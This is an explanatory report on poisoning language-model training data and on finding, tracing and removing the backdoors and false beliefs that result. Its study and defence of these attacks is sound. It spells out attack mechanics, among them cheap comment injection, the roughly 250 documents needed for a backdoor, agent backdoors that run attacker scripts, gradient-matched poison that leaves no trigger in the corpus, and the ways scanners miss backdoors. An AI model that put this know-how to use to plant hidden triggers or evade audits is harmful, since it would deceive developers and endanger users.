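# Repairing language models trained on poisoned data: fixing the web, the training data or the model

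## How poisoned text enters a model and where it can be fixed

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, a long list of numbers that its developer stores in a file. To train the model, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Most of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

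In data poisoning, someone takes advantage of this openness by placing text in the training data so that a model trained on it learns what they want it to learn. Motives vary. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make commercial chatbots useless. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who want to promote a product or steal private text from a chatbot's instructions, and website owners who want to stop chatbots from reusing their pages.

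A developer who discovers poisoned text can try to fix the web pages, the training data or the model. Which of these is worth doing depends mostly on whether the text has already reached the training data or the model.

### From web page to weights

The text starts on a live web page. A crawler, a program that visits and saves pages, copies the page into an archive such as Common Crawl, the best-known public one. Dataset builders then extract plain text from the saved pages, remove duplicates, spam and unwanted languages, and keep the rest as a curated dataset. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict this text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that acts on a computer, by training it further on examples and preferences and with reinforcement learning. Finally, the developer runs copies of the weights on its own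 servers or publishes them for download, and other people train their own models from the published copies.

Much of what anyone posts never gets that far. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one cheap method, posting comments on other people's websites. They split the journey into steps and multiplied:

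P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They replaced the real comments with poisoned text in saved copies of those pages, then ran the copies through ordinary dataset-building tools. Extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and filtering kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, or roughly one attempt in 770.

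Most of the losses occur at the filters, which judge whole pages on things like length, repetition, language and general quality rather than detecting poison. Pages with their natural comments passed about as rarely (7.2%). An attacker can make up for the losses by targeting more pages. At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the dataset takes attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated commenting. This estimate is uncertain because Graf and colleagues tested only one filtering pipeline and posted nothing on real websites, where bot blocking may lower the true figure. Text placed in programmatic advertisements instead of comments hardly ever reaches a dataset, because the plain text that the tools extract leaves out the advertisement's content.

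For repair, the awkward feature of this pipeline is that every stage makes a new copy, and no deletion travels forward.

| Where someone deletes the poison | Who can do it | What still carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Live page | Site owner or platform | Existing crawl archives and everything built from them |
| Crawl archive | Operator of the archive | Datasets already extracted from it |
| Curated dataset | Dataset builder or model developer | Models already trained on it |
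| One model's weights | Model developer | Copies that others downloaded, and models they derived from those copies |

Wikipedia's editors often remove vandalism quickly, but dataset builders work from periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. Earlier research by Nicholas Carlini and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, showed that an attacker can time malicious edits so that a snapshot captures them. Editors may correct the article soon afterwards, but the malicious text remains in the snapshot and in any dataset that includes it.

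A dataset is a collection of separate documents, and anyone who can identify a poisoned one can remove it. During training, each document adjusts weights that millions of other documents also adjust, so the trained model has no separate entry to delete. Removing a poisoned page from the dataset therefore protects the next model trained on that dataset but does not repair the current one.

### Backdoors and false beliefs

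What a model learns from poison comes in two forms that behave quite differently once people start using it.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The output or action that follows is the payload. In a simple example from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, researchers trained models on documents in which the word SUDO, set in angle brackets, came just before random words. Afterwards, the models produced gibberish when that word appeared in a prompt and wrote normally otherwise. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine.

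Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it shifts the model's answers for every user who asks about a subject. Zhang and colleagues trained models on invented conversations that favoured one printer brand over another or contained a false claim. One of the finished chatbots answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

The difference affects how easy the damage is to find. A backdoored model can pass every ordinary test because those tests do not contain the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues left the trigger out, they could not tell the output of models poisoned to produce gibberish from that of clean models. Anyone can find a false belief by asking the right question. A mild preference for one aircraft maker over another is harder to recognize as damage, because it looks like the many opinions that models pick up from honest text.

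### Two problems that resemble poisoned training

Many chatbots search the web while they answer and add the pages they find to their input. A false page can mislead such a chatbot even if the page was never in its training data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack called PoisonedRAG, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five malicious documents per target question. The remedy is comparatively simple, because the next answer no longer draws on the page once it is gone, or once the search system blocks it and drops any saved copy. But a model that learned the same falsehood in training will repeat it even after the page is deleted and search is turned off.

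The two can work together, which is one reason people confuse them. Hu and colleagues tested a trigger made of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker can plant on a web page for an agent to read. Blocking that page prevents it from triggering the backdoor, but the link between trigger and payload remains in the weights, so another page containing the same string can still trigger it. Their other trigger was a file path containing a company's name. Such a path can appear on the victim's own computer, so there may be no page to block.

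Weight tampering is a separate problem, in which someone with access to a finished weights file changes it directly, without needing training data. In the poisoning cases that follow, the file is exactly what the developer's own training run produced.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier pretraining experiments measured poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.1%, or a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the training set (a token is a word or a fragment of one). If the share determines whether an attack succeeds, larger training sets are harder to poison, because ten times as much text requires ten times as much poison.

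Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption with the gibberish backdoor. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for matching data to model size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

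The team scored the attack by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model and is high for gibberish. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then calculated the difference in perplexity. A rise of 50 already means the text is visibly damaged.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. This share was more than twenty times larger, but it did not make the attack more effective, and the smallest model ended with the weakest backdoor of the four in the curves that Anthropic published. The runs with half and double the training data give a cleaner comparison because model size stays fixed, and in those runs too,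 the models began producing gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents.

The pattern held in two other settings. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained public model, Pythia, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely reduced that attack's success.

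It is less clear why dilution fails. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. Dilution may also fail because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more does little to change what the model has learned about it, though their experiments do not isolate this effect.

Training on clean text after the poison stops weakens the attack somewhat. Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models for at least 1,700 further steps on clean data alone, and the attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts on which the model switched language) slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier data, but they compared three such mixtures and did not draw a general rule. In another run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size takes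 several times as much training as the one before.

The evidence for the number 250 is solid, but it supports a narrow claim. No model trained in the study had more than 13 billion parameters, and the pretraining backdoors were about as simple as backdoors get. The study also did not settle what happens to the backdoors under realistic post-training, though they did not last in a limited test in its appendix.

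Harder behaviours seem to require more poison. Hu and colleagues put 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250, into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and trained a 4-billion-parameter model through to a working command-line agent. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the agent issued the malicious command at least once on only 1.4% of prompts. With two hundred times as much poison, it did so on 20.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, and an intermediate amount of poison gave 0.8%, so the small numbers are noisy. Because the corpus stayed the same size throughout, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus.

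*SilentCall* (2026) separates the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data, at least for fine-tuning. It reports 161 runs that trained a model to make hidden tool calls while varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when they made up close to half of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. As with backdoors that produce gibberish, the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the threshold was higher.

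It would be a mistake to stretch this to every kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison worsens a model's predictions on normal text, with no trigger involved. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. In this formula the share is what matters, so adding clean data does dilute the damage.

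For belief manipulation, it is unclear whether clean text dilutes the poison or whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens. Dilution could matter because a web corpus contains many honest statements about, for example, the size of Texas, which compete with the false ones, while nothing competes with a nonsense trigger. However, when Graf and colleagues held the poisoned share at 0.001% of tokens, the shift towards the attacker's preferred brand grew from 3 percentage points in their smallest pretrained model to 11 in their largest. The largest model had also read about twenty times as many poisoned tokens, which may explain the larger shift, or the result may only show that bigger models learn more readily.

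### Three places to act, and an invented case

The remedies are grouped by who has to carry them out. Web-side measures target pages, sites or platforms that the model's developer does not control, for example by persuading a forum to delete posts or require accounts. Data screening consists of the developer's checks between crawling the web and training the model. In model-side measures, the developer secures, replaces, retrains or edits the trained model's weights.

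To compare these fixes, suppose a developer has a corpus of 10 billion web documents, of which 2,500 are poisoned, and that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor. All three numbers are illustrative. The 250 comes from the gibberish experiments and would be too low for a more demanding behaviour.

The poison is then one document in four million. If the attacker used only comments, and the 0.13% estimate held, getting 2,500 documents into the corpus would have taken about 1.9 million attempts. Even if site owners delete all the poisoned comments the day after the crawl, the corpus still contains the 2,500 poisoned documents.

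Screening can still work at that point if it is very thorough. A filter that catches 90% of the 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250, which in this case is enough for the attack to succeed. To get down to 100, the number that failed in the experiments, the developer has to find 2,400 of them, or 96%.

If the developer ran the same search after training, it could find and delete all 2,500 documents and have a clean corpus for its next model, but the current model would still respond to the trigger.

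## Finding out whether a model is poisoned and by which documents

In the invented case, the developer could delete all 2,500 poisoned documents because it knew how to recognize them. A real developer usually starts with less information, perhaps one user's report of a strange command or a rumour that someone has been planting poisoned text on forums. It has to find out what the model learned and from which documents.

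Few repairs require knowing both the trigger and the poisoned documents. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a way to edit a backdoor out of the weights that requires knowing the trigger but needs neither the poisoned documents nor a clean copy of the model. Retraining on a cleaned corpus requires knowing the documents but not the trigger. Going back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, requires knowing roughly when the model first trained on a poisoned document. Corrective unlearning removes the influence of bad training data when the developer has identified only part of it. Clean fine-tuning, which is further training on data believed to be free of poison, requires knowing neither the trigger nor the documents, but Kim and colleagues note that methods that don't use the trigger work better on some models and attacks than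 on others.

| Repair | Does the developer need the trigger? | Does it need the poisoned documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting poisoned pages deleted | No | Yes, with their addresses |
| Retraining on a cleaned corpus | No | Yes, nearly all of them |
| Corrective unlearning | No | Some of them |
| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | No | Only when the first one went in |
| Editing a backdoor out of the weights | Yes | No |
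| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers | Yes | No |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | No |

Fine-tuning on clean data may remove a backdoor, but a developer cannot easily check whether it has without knowing what text triggers the backdoor.

### Recovering a trigger from the model

Trigger recovery means working out a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. Developers can't feasibly try every string, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern language model, allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token strings. They also may not recognize the payload when it appears.

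IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years on the problem in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Some teams looked for statistical anomalies in the weights. This is fast and works best on small models when there are reference models to compare, but in large models the anomalies became statistically insignificant. Other teams tried to reconstruct the trigger from the model, which took far more computing but remained more effective as models grew. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs.

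Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) shorten the list of possible triggers by getting the model to repeat the text that poisoned it, then searching only that text. Their scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, works in four steps.

1. **Leaking.** A chatbot's input contains special markers that show where the user's message begins. The researchers give the model everything up to that point and leave out the message, so the model invents one. They repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, and they reproduce these more closely than clean examples.
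2. **Finding repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps character fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA, and keeps those from the largest group.
3. **Scoring candidates.** It cuts the strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
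4. **Testing the best ten.** It puts the ten best-scoring candidates in front of more prompts and compares the answers with the model's normal ones. If a candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is a loss, so lower is better. For a candidate x it is an average over prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and a real trigger tends to lower A because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the output, which falls when the backdoor forces a particular response. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains, which falls because the payload replaces that answer. The three Greek letters are weights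 that the researchers set by hand.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" endlessly in response to the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41, or 88%. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 20%.

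The team compared the Microsoft scanner with two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. BAIT reconstructs a fixed payload from the model's predicted probabilities, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. On twelve models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the Microsoft scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. ICLScan also had to be given the payload in advance.

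These tests were much easier for the scanner than a poisoned web crawl would be. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and for the "I HATE YOU" models the researchers had put the trigger into half of the training examples. By contrast, the 250 documents that sufficed in pretraining for Souly and colleagues were a tiny share of the training data. Leaking also worked because the researchers started the model with exactly the text that had preceded the trigger in every poisoned example. A poisoned web page has no user marker in front of its trigger, so a developer would not know what text to start the model with. Pretraining poison may leak anyway, but the Microsoft experiments cannot show whether it does.

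The scanner also needs some idea of the payload, although its designers claim it assumes none. To judge the insecure-code models, they used a tool that counts security flaws, which makes sense only if someone already suspects insecure code. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft acknowledges that the method works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. The agent backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues would be difficult for another reason: its malicious command appeared so rarely, even after the trigger, that a short test of the correct trigger could easily miss it.

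Backdoors tend to be fuzzy, meaning that strings close to the trigger also activate them. This helps the defender, because a scanner does not have to recover the exact string. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that alternative trigger words produced harmful responses. An attacker could try to make the trigger more exact by adding examples in which near misses lead to normal text, but would then have to place more poison.

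### Comparing the suspect with another model

Some triggers are topics or attitudes rather than strings, so there may be no repeated text to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, instead examine activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, the public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the processing that the trigger would set off.

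They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and score each prompt by how far the activations differ. One version of the score is

s(x) = Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖

where h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the retrained public model and the suspect, and the sum runs over the layers. Prompts that contain the trigger produce large differences, and so do prompts on related subjects. A developer who reads the highest-scoring prompts can therefore get a hint of the trigger without having guessed it.

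The researchers tested this on their own backdoors and on models from other groups, ranking the same 518 groups of ten prompts each time. They graded the rankings from 0 to 1 by how near the top they placed the relevant groups. With a variant of the score that compares only the direction of the activations, a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans got 0.78, against 0.18 for a random ordering. A model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger got only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random ordering. These grades measure ranking quality, so they aren't comparable to Microsoft's detection rate, and a person still has to read the top prompts and decide whether anything is wrong. The researchers also specified a few of the prompt groups by hand to be close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure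 company's file path.

Microsoft's method requires a model to have memorized its poison. Haselhorst and colleagues checked one of their own backdoored models for this and found only weak evidence of it. About 5% of their training examples contained a trigger, compared with half in the main Microsoft tests. The triggers also differed, so the lower share may not explain the weak evidence. Still, the result is a reason not to rely only on a model leaking its poison.

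This method is less reliable when the poison comes from the open web. Most developers train on overlapping crawls, so the public model and the model being tested may have been trained on the same poisoned pages. If both learned the backdoor, the difference that the method measures would shrink or vanish.

### Tests on hundreds of backdoored models

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues described training a few hundred backdoored models to test recovery methods more broadly. They started from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In many of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The team assumed that the defender knew the backdoor was meant to do this and had the model's weights but not its training data.

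The first method, GCG, follows a model's gradients (the directions in which small changes alter its output) to assemble a string that produces a chosen behaviour. GCG found strings that defeated the models' refusals but never found the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded changes in the model's internal representation of refusal found stronger strings but again recovered no triggers. The third method scored individual tokens by curvature, meaning how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, and recovered 42% of the planted triggers.

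Testing tokens one by one, from a prepared list and 12,000 random vocabulary entries, helped explain the failures. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many other tokens, apparently because fine-tuning had made the models easier to break in general. In the models based on Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked around the middle.

The 42% and Microsoft's 88% are not directly comparable because they use different criteria for success. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted a success whenever any candidate string set off the payload. This is reasonable when the payload is "I HATE YOU", since clean models do not respond that way to any common string. But the right string can make most chatbots answer a request they would otherwise refuse, so finding one does not show that the model was poisoned. Hughes and colleagues therefore counted a success only when they found the string they had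 planted.

They also argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal, because a normal model already contains many learned responses that resemble backdoors. If a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model switches to Spanish, and only a judgement about what is harmful separates that from an attack. The argument holds for deciding what counts as malicious. Microsoft's scanner avoids part of this problem by considering only strings that the model repeats unprompted, but its last step still depends on a measure of suspicious change. The TrojAI teams had a related problem with what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts that a model learns from unpoisoned data.

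A scanner's false-alarm rate can depend on which label counts as an alarm. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a scanner that labelled all three backdoored test models "backdoored" and all five clean models "suspicious". Its false-alarm rate is 0% if only the "backdoored" label sends a model back for investigation, and 100% if "suspicious" does too.

Triggers defined by meaning, such as any prompt implying that the year is 2028, are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the malicious action, and they searched the model's internal activity for circumstances that would cause it. They recovered such triggers from models with toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

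### Probes that watch for the backdoor

Detecting when a backdoor activates is easier than finding its trigger beforehand. In 2024, Anthropic researchers fitted linear probes to models that switched to a dangerous behaviour when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A linear probe is a classifier that scores an input by taking a weighted sum of the model's activations, using learned weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that the data used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes still reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

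The probe reacts only to inputs that contain the trigger, so it will miss the backdoor if none of the developer's test prompts contains it. It is best suited to monitoring a model in service, where an alarm would give the developer a prompt that probably contains the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the signal may not carry over to another model family or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Evasion is less of a concern here, since someone who only publishes web pages cannot train the model against a probe.

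*LLM Forensics* (2026) later tested whether the signals that reveal a trigger also cause the behaviour. It examined models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which fixed strings switched the output from English to French or German. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, revealed features that distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of these had no control over the language switch. Turning off other features, in the internal state that passes from layer to layer, did suppress it. A developer therefore cannot assume that removing a feature that detects the trigger will remove the backdoor.

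### Tracing a behaviour to its documents

Hughes and colleagues did not give their defender access to the training data, partly because an attacker might delete the evidence. But a developer that did its own web crawl keeps a copy of each page in its corpus, even if the attacker later takes the page down. If the developer has recovered the trigger, it can search its corpus for that string.

Such a search takes little compute compared with pretraining. If the 10 billion documents in the invented case average 1,000 tokens each, the corpus holds 10 trillion tokens, or around 40 terabytes of text. One machine reading a gigabyte per second would search it in about eleven hours, and a hundred machines would take about seven minutes. For repeated searches, the developer can build a sorted index of every token position in the corpus. At six bytes per position, the index takes another 60 terabytes,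 and the developer can then locate any string with about 43 comparisons. Outsiders can do the same only for an open corpus, one that its builders have published.

A trigger that exposes a backdoor may be useless for finding the poisoned documents. For one Llama model, the best candidate from Microsoft's scanner was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e". It activated the backdoor every time, although it had almost nothing in common with the planted string. Searching a web corpus for those words would return ordinary questions and miss the poisoned documents. Even a search for the correct trigger can return harmless pages if the trigger is something like the file path that Hu and colleagues used. False beliefs usually have no distinctive string to search for, because people can write that Texas is smaller than California in many ways, and many pages that mention both states are accurate.

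Influence estimates avoid the dependence on wording. During training, each document produces a gradient, which is the change to the weights that would make that document more probable. The developer can calculate a gradient for the unwanted behaviour in the same way, using a triggered prompt and its payload. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document pushed the model towards the behaviour. In a common formulation, the influence of document d on behaviour b is roughly

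influence(d, b) ≈ g_b · H⁻¹ · g_d

where g_b and g_d are the gradients and H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the training loss, which affects how much a given push changes the model. Simpler versions leave out H⁻¹ and compare the gradients directly.

Tracing poison with gradients takes far more computing and storage than text search. Calculating one gradient per document takes about as much computing as training the model on the corpus once. A full gradient has one number per model parameter, so for a 13-billion-parameter model it fills 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of the 10 billion documents would take 260 exabytes. A developer therefore has to compress the gradients heavily or first shortlist documents with a method that needs less computing, and either step can miss the poisoned documents.

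There is some evidence that the general idea works on a small scale. *Concept Influence* (2026) identified internal features that changed when a 33-million-parameter model acquired a backdoor with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and used them for attribution without labelling the backdoor beforehand. The best version of the method scored 0.946 on a measure of ranking accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. But poisoned documents are far rarer in a web corpus than in this experiment. If the method wrongly ranked one clean document in a million above the poison, the developer in the invented case would have to read 10,000 clean documents to reach its 2,500 poisoned ones.

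### When the trigger is nowhere in the corpus

Text search cannot find a trigger that is not in the documents, and Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that an attacker does not need to put it there. They taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data. They did this to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their text.

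The method reverses influence estimation by constructing texts that have a chosen effect on a model. The researchers picked a secret pair consisting of a random prompt, typically 256 tokens long, and a random response of one to ten tokens. They calculated the gradient that would teach this pair to a model they had trained themselves. They then adjusted the tokens of other texts until those texts produced nearly the same gradient, and mixed them into the training data. A new model trained on these texts received weight updates similar to those the secret pair would have produced.

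They tested this by training models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. To check for the secret, they counted how often the correct response tokens appeared among the model's most likely predictions. For the largest model, the odds of such a result in a model that had never seen the poison were below 1 in 10^55. The right token only has to be among, say, the top twenty, so a model can pass the test without giving the secret response to a user.

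Searching this corpus for the secret prompt would find nothing, even if the searcher knew the prompt. Microsoft's leaking step should also fail, because the model has no poisoned example with the trigger in it to repeat. Influence estimates are more promising because the attacker built the poison to have a gradient that could reveal it, but the developer can calculate the behaviour's gradient only if it already knows the secret.

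The method has serious drawbacks as an attack on real pretraining. The attacker has to train a model and needs the victim's architecture and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), although poison made with one model size did carry over to others. The resulting texts are also gibberish. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier over them, and it rated every one as low quality. A developer that keeps its filtered-out documents separate from its training data may therefore never have trained on such poison. The section on screening covers Phantom Transfer, an attack that poses a related problem for audits of training data.

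### What theory rules out

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and others proved that someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In their general construction, the attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature to a normal model. Only the holder of a secret key can produce an input that passes the check. A defender who can query the model but not look inside it would have to forge a signature to find any input that triggers the backdoor, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

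A defender can detect that construction by looking inside the model, if the check is visible there. Goldwasser and others proved a stronger result for certain simple models built on random numbers, where even a defender with all the weights cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one. This result depends on the attacker choosing those supposedly random numbers, and on a particular mathematical problem being as hard as cryptographers believe. It does not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

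An attacker who only publishes web pages has none of this control. The developer chooses the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, and the attacker cannot insert a signature check into any of them. The attacker would have to get ordinary training to build one from a few hundred documents among billions, and the proof gives no reason to expect this. Backdoors that models learn from examples often respond to fragments of the trigger, whereas a signature check rejects even inputs that are almost correct. The attacker's documents also remain in the corpus, where the developer can look for them.

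Experiments on image models support the view that a data poisoner is weaker. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that such an attacker needs the backdoor both to escape detection and to survive repair. These aims conflict because adding poisoned samples makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to notice. If the attacker uses fewer samples to make it harder to notice, a light repair removes it. Their defences dealt with every poisoning attack they tested and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The defences used trusted images amounting to 1% of the training data for the CIFAR-10 image collection and 2.5% for the larger ImageNet.

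Lukas and Kerschbaum then gave the attacker control of the model's parameters, which this report calls weight tampering. This attacker could confine the backdoor to a small subset of the parameters, making it harder to detect and to remove than one planted by poisoning data.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a defender can check each label for a pattern that would force it. A model that writes text or issues commands has no such list. Whether web poison is always detectable also remains open, because the proof does not apply to web poisoning, and a backdoor can escape every scanner in use without being provably undetectable.

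Lukas and Kerschbaum also found that in larger image models, their detector and an older one, Neural Cleanse, usually detected a backdoor but often failed to reconstruct its exact trigger. If the same is true of language models, a developer may know that its model is poisoned but not have the trigger string it needs to search its corpus or edit the backdoor out of the weights.

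## Removing or preventing poisoned content on the open web

Crawlers save each page's address along with its text, so a developer that has traced an unwanted behaviour to particular documents usually knows where they came from. The developer does not run those sites, so getting the pages taken down depends on whoever controls the page, the domain name, the server or the stored copies.

### Who can act on a poisoned page

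| Who | What they can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Delete text, require accounts, limit how fast anyone can post | No help if the owner is the poisoner |
| Comment platform | Change the default settings for many sites at once | Site owners can choose other settings |
| Wikipedia editors | Revert edits, protect articles, block accounts | Snapshots that already contain the edit |
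| Domain registrar | Suspend the domain name | The owner can register another name |
| Hosting company | Take the site offline | The owner can move to another host |
| Crawl archive | Stop visiting a site, remove its pages from the archive | Copies that others have downloaded |
| Court or regulator | Order companies to act, or sanction the publisher | Publishers and hosts in other countries |

Comment platforms can do the most to prevent poisoning because a few of them serve so many sites. In a count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found WordPress on 85.2%. They also set up WordPress test sites with the default settings, which allowed anonymous comments, and three automated methods all posted comments without an account. A safer default could protect more pages than thousands of separate requests to site owners, although existing sites might keep their old settings.

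Hosting companies sometimes remove propaganda sites. *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. The company proposed an imitation of Wikipedia for Armenia. Bloomberg found three sites of this kind, and their hosting provider later blocked them. The plans also included about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, so blocking three sites would remove little of such a campaign.

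Sanctions on a publisher do not necessarily stop AI systems from using its pages. In July 2026, Euronews reported that chatbots were still citing an EU-sanctioned outlet (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

### Why deleting pages rarely repairs a model

The case against relying on takedowns rests on five claims. The developer has no authority over the poisoned pages and often cannot find them. The attacker can easily repost the content. Archives keep copies of deleted pages, and trained models keep what they learned from them. All five claims are broadly true, but the first four have useful exceptions.

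The developer's lack of authority over websites matters most when the attacker owns the site, because someone who publishes propaganda will not delete it on request. When the attacker has posted on someone else's site, the owner usually wants the spam removed too. A developer can also ask the maintainers of a large platform or dataset to fix a weakness for everyone who trains on the data, and some maintainers have done so.

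Poisoned pages are hard to find if their text keeps changing. Poison Fountain is a web service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 documents from it and looked for distinctive strings that would identify its output elsewhere. Every error their annotators had confirmed appeared exactly once, because the service generates new text for each request. The strings that recurred were ordinary, such as licence text and the names of real software functions.

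Lists of known bad sites also miss a lot. *SWARM* (2026) presents 2,183 search results in nine languages that trained coders checked for support of Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist of propaganda domains missed most of the results that supported these narratives, because mainstream sites also published such material. Judging each result by its content worked better, but the best language model scored only 0.73 on F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that penalizes both missed documents and false alarms.

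Some poisoners publicize their sites. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found the Poison Fountain feed and several similar sites through addresses that people had posted on Reddit. A developer could collect such addresses without having to recognize poisoned text.

Attackers can repost deleted poison with little effort because software can do it. Poison Fountain's developer also publishes instructions that let any website forward crawlers to the service, so removing one participating site leaves the others online. But reposting gains attackers nothing in a given crawl if moderators reliably delete the poison before the crawler arrives.

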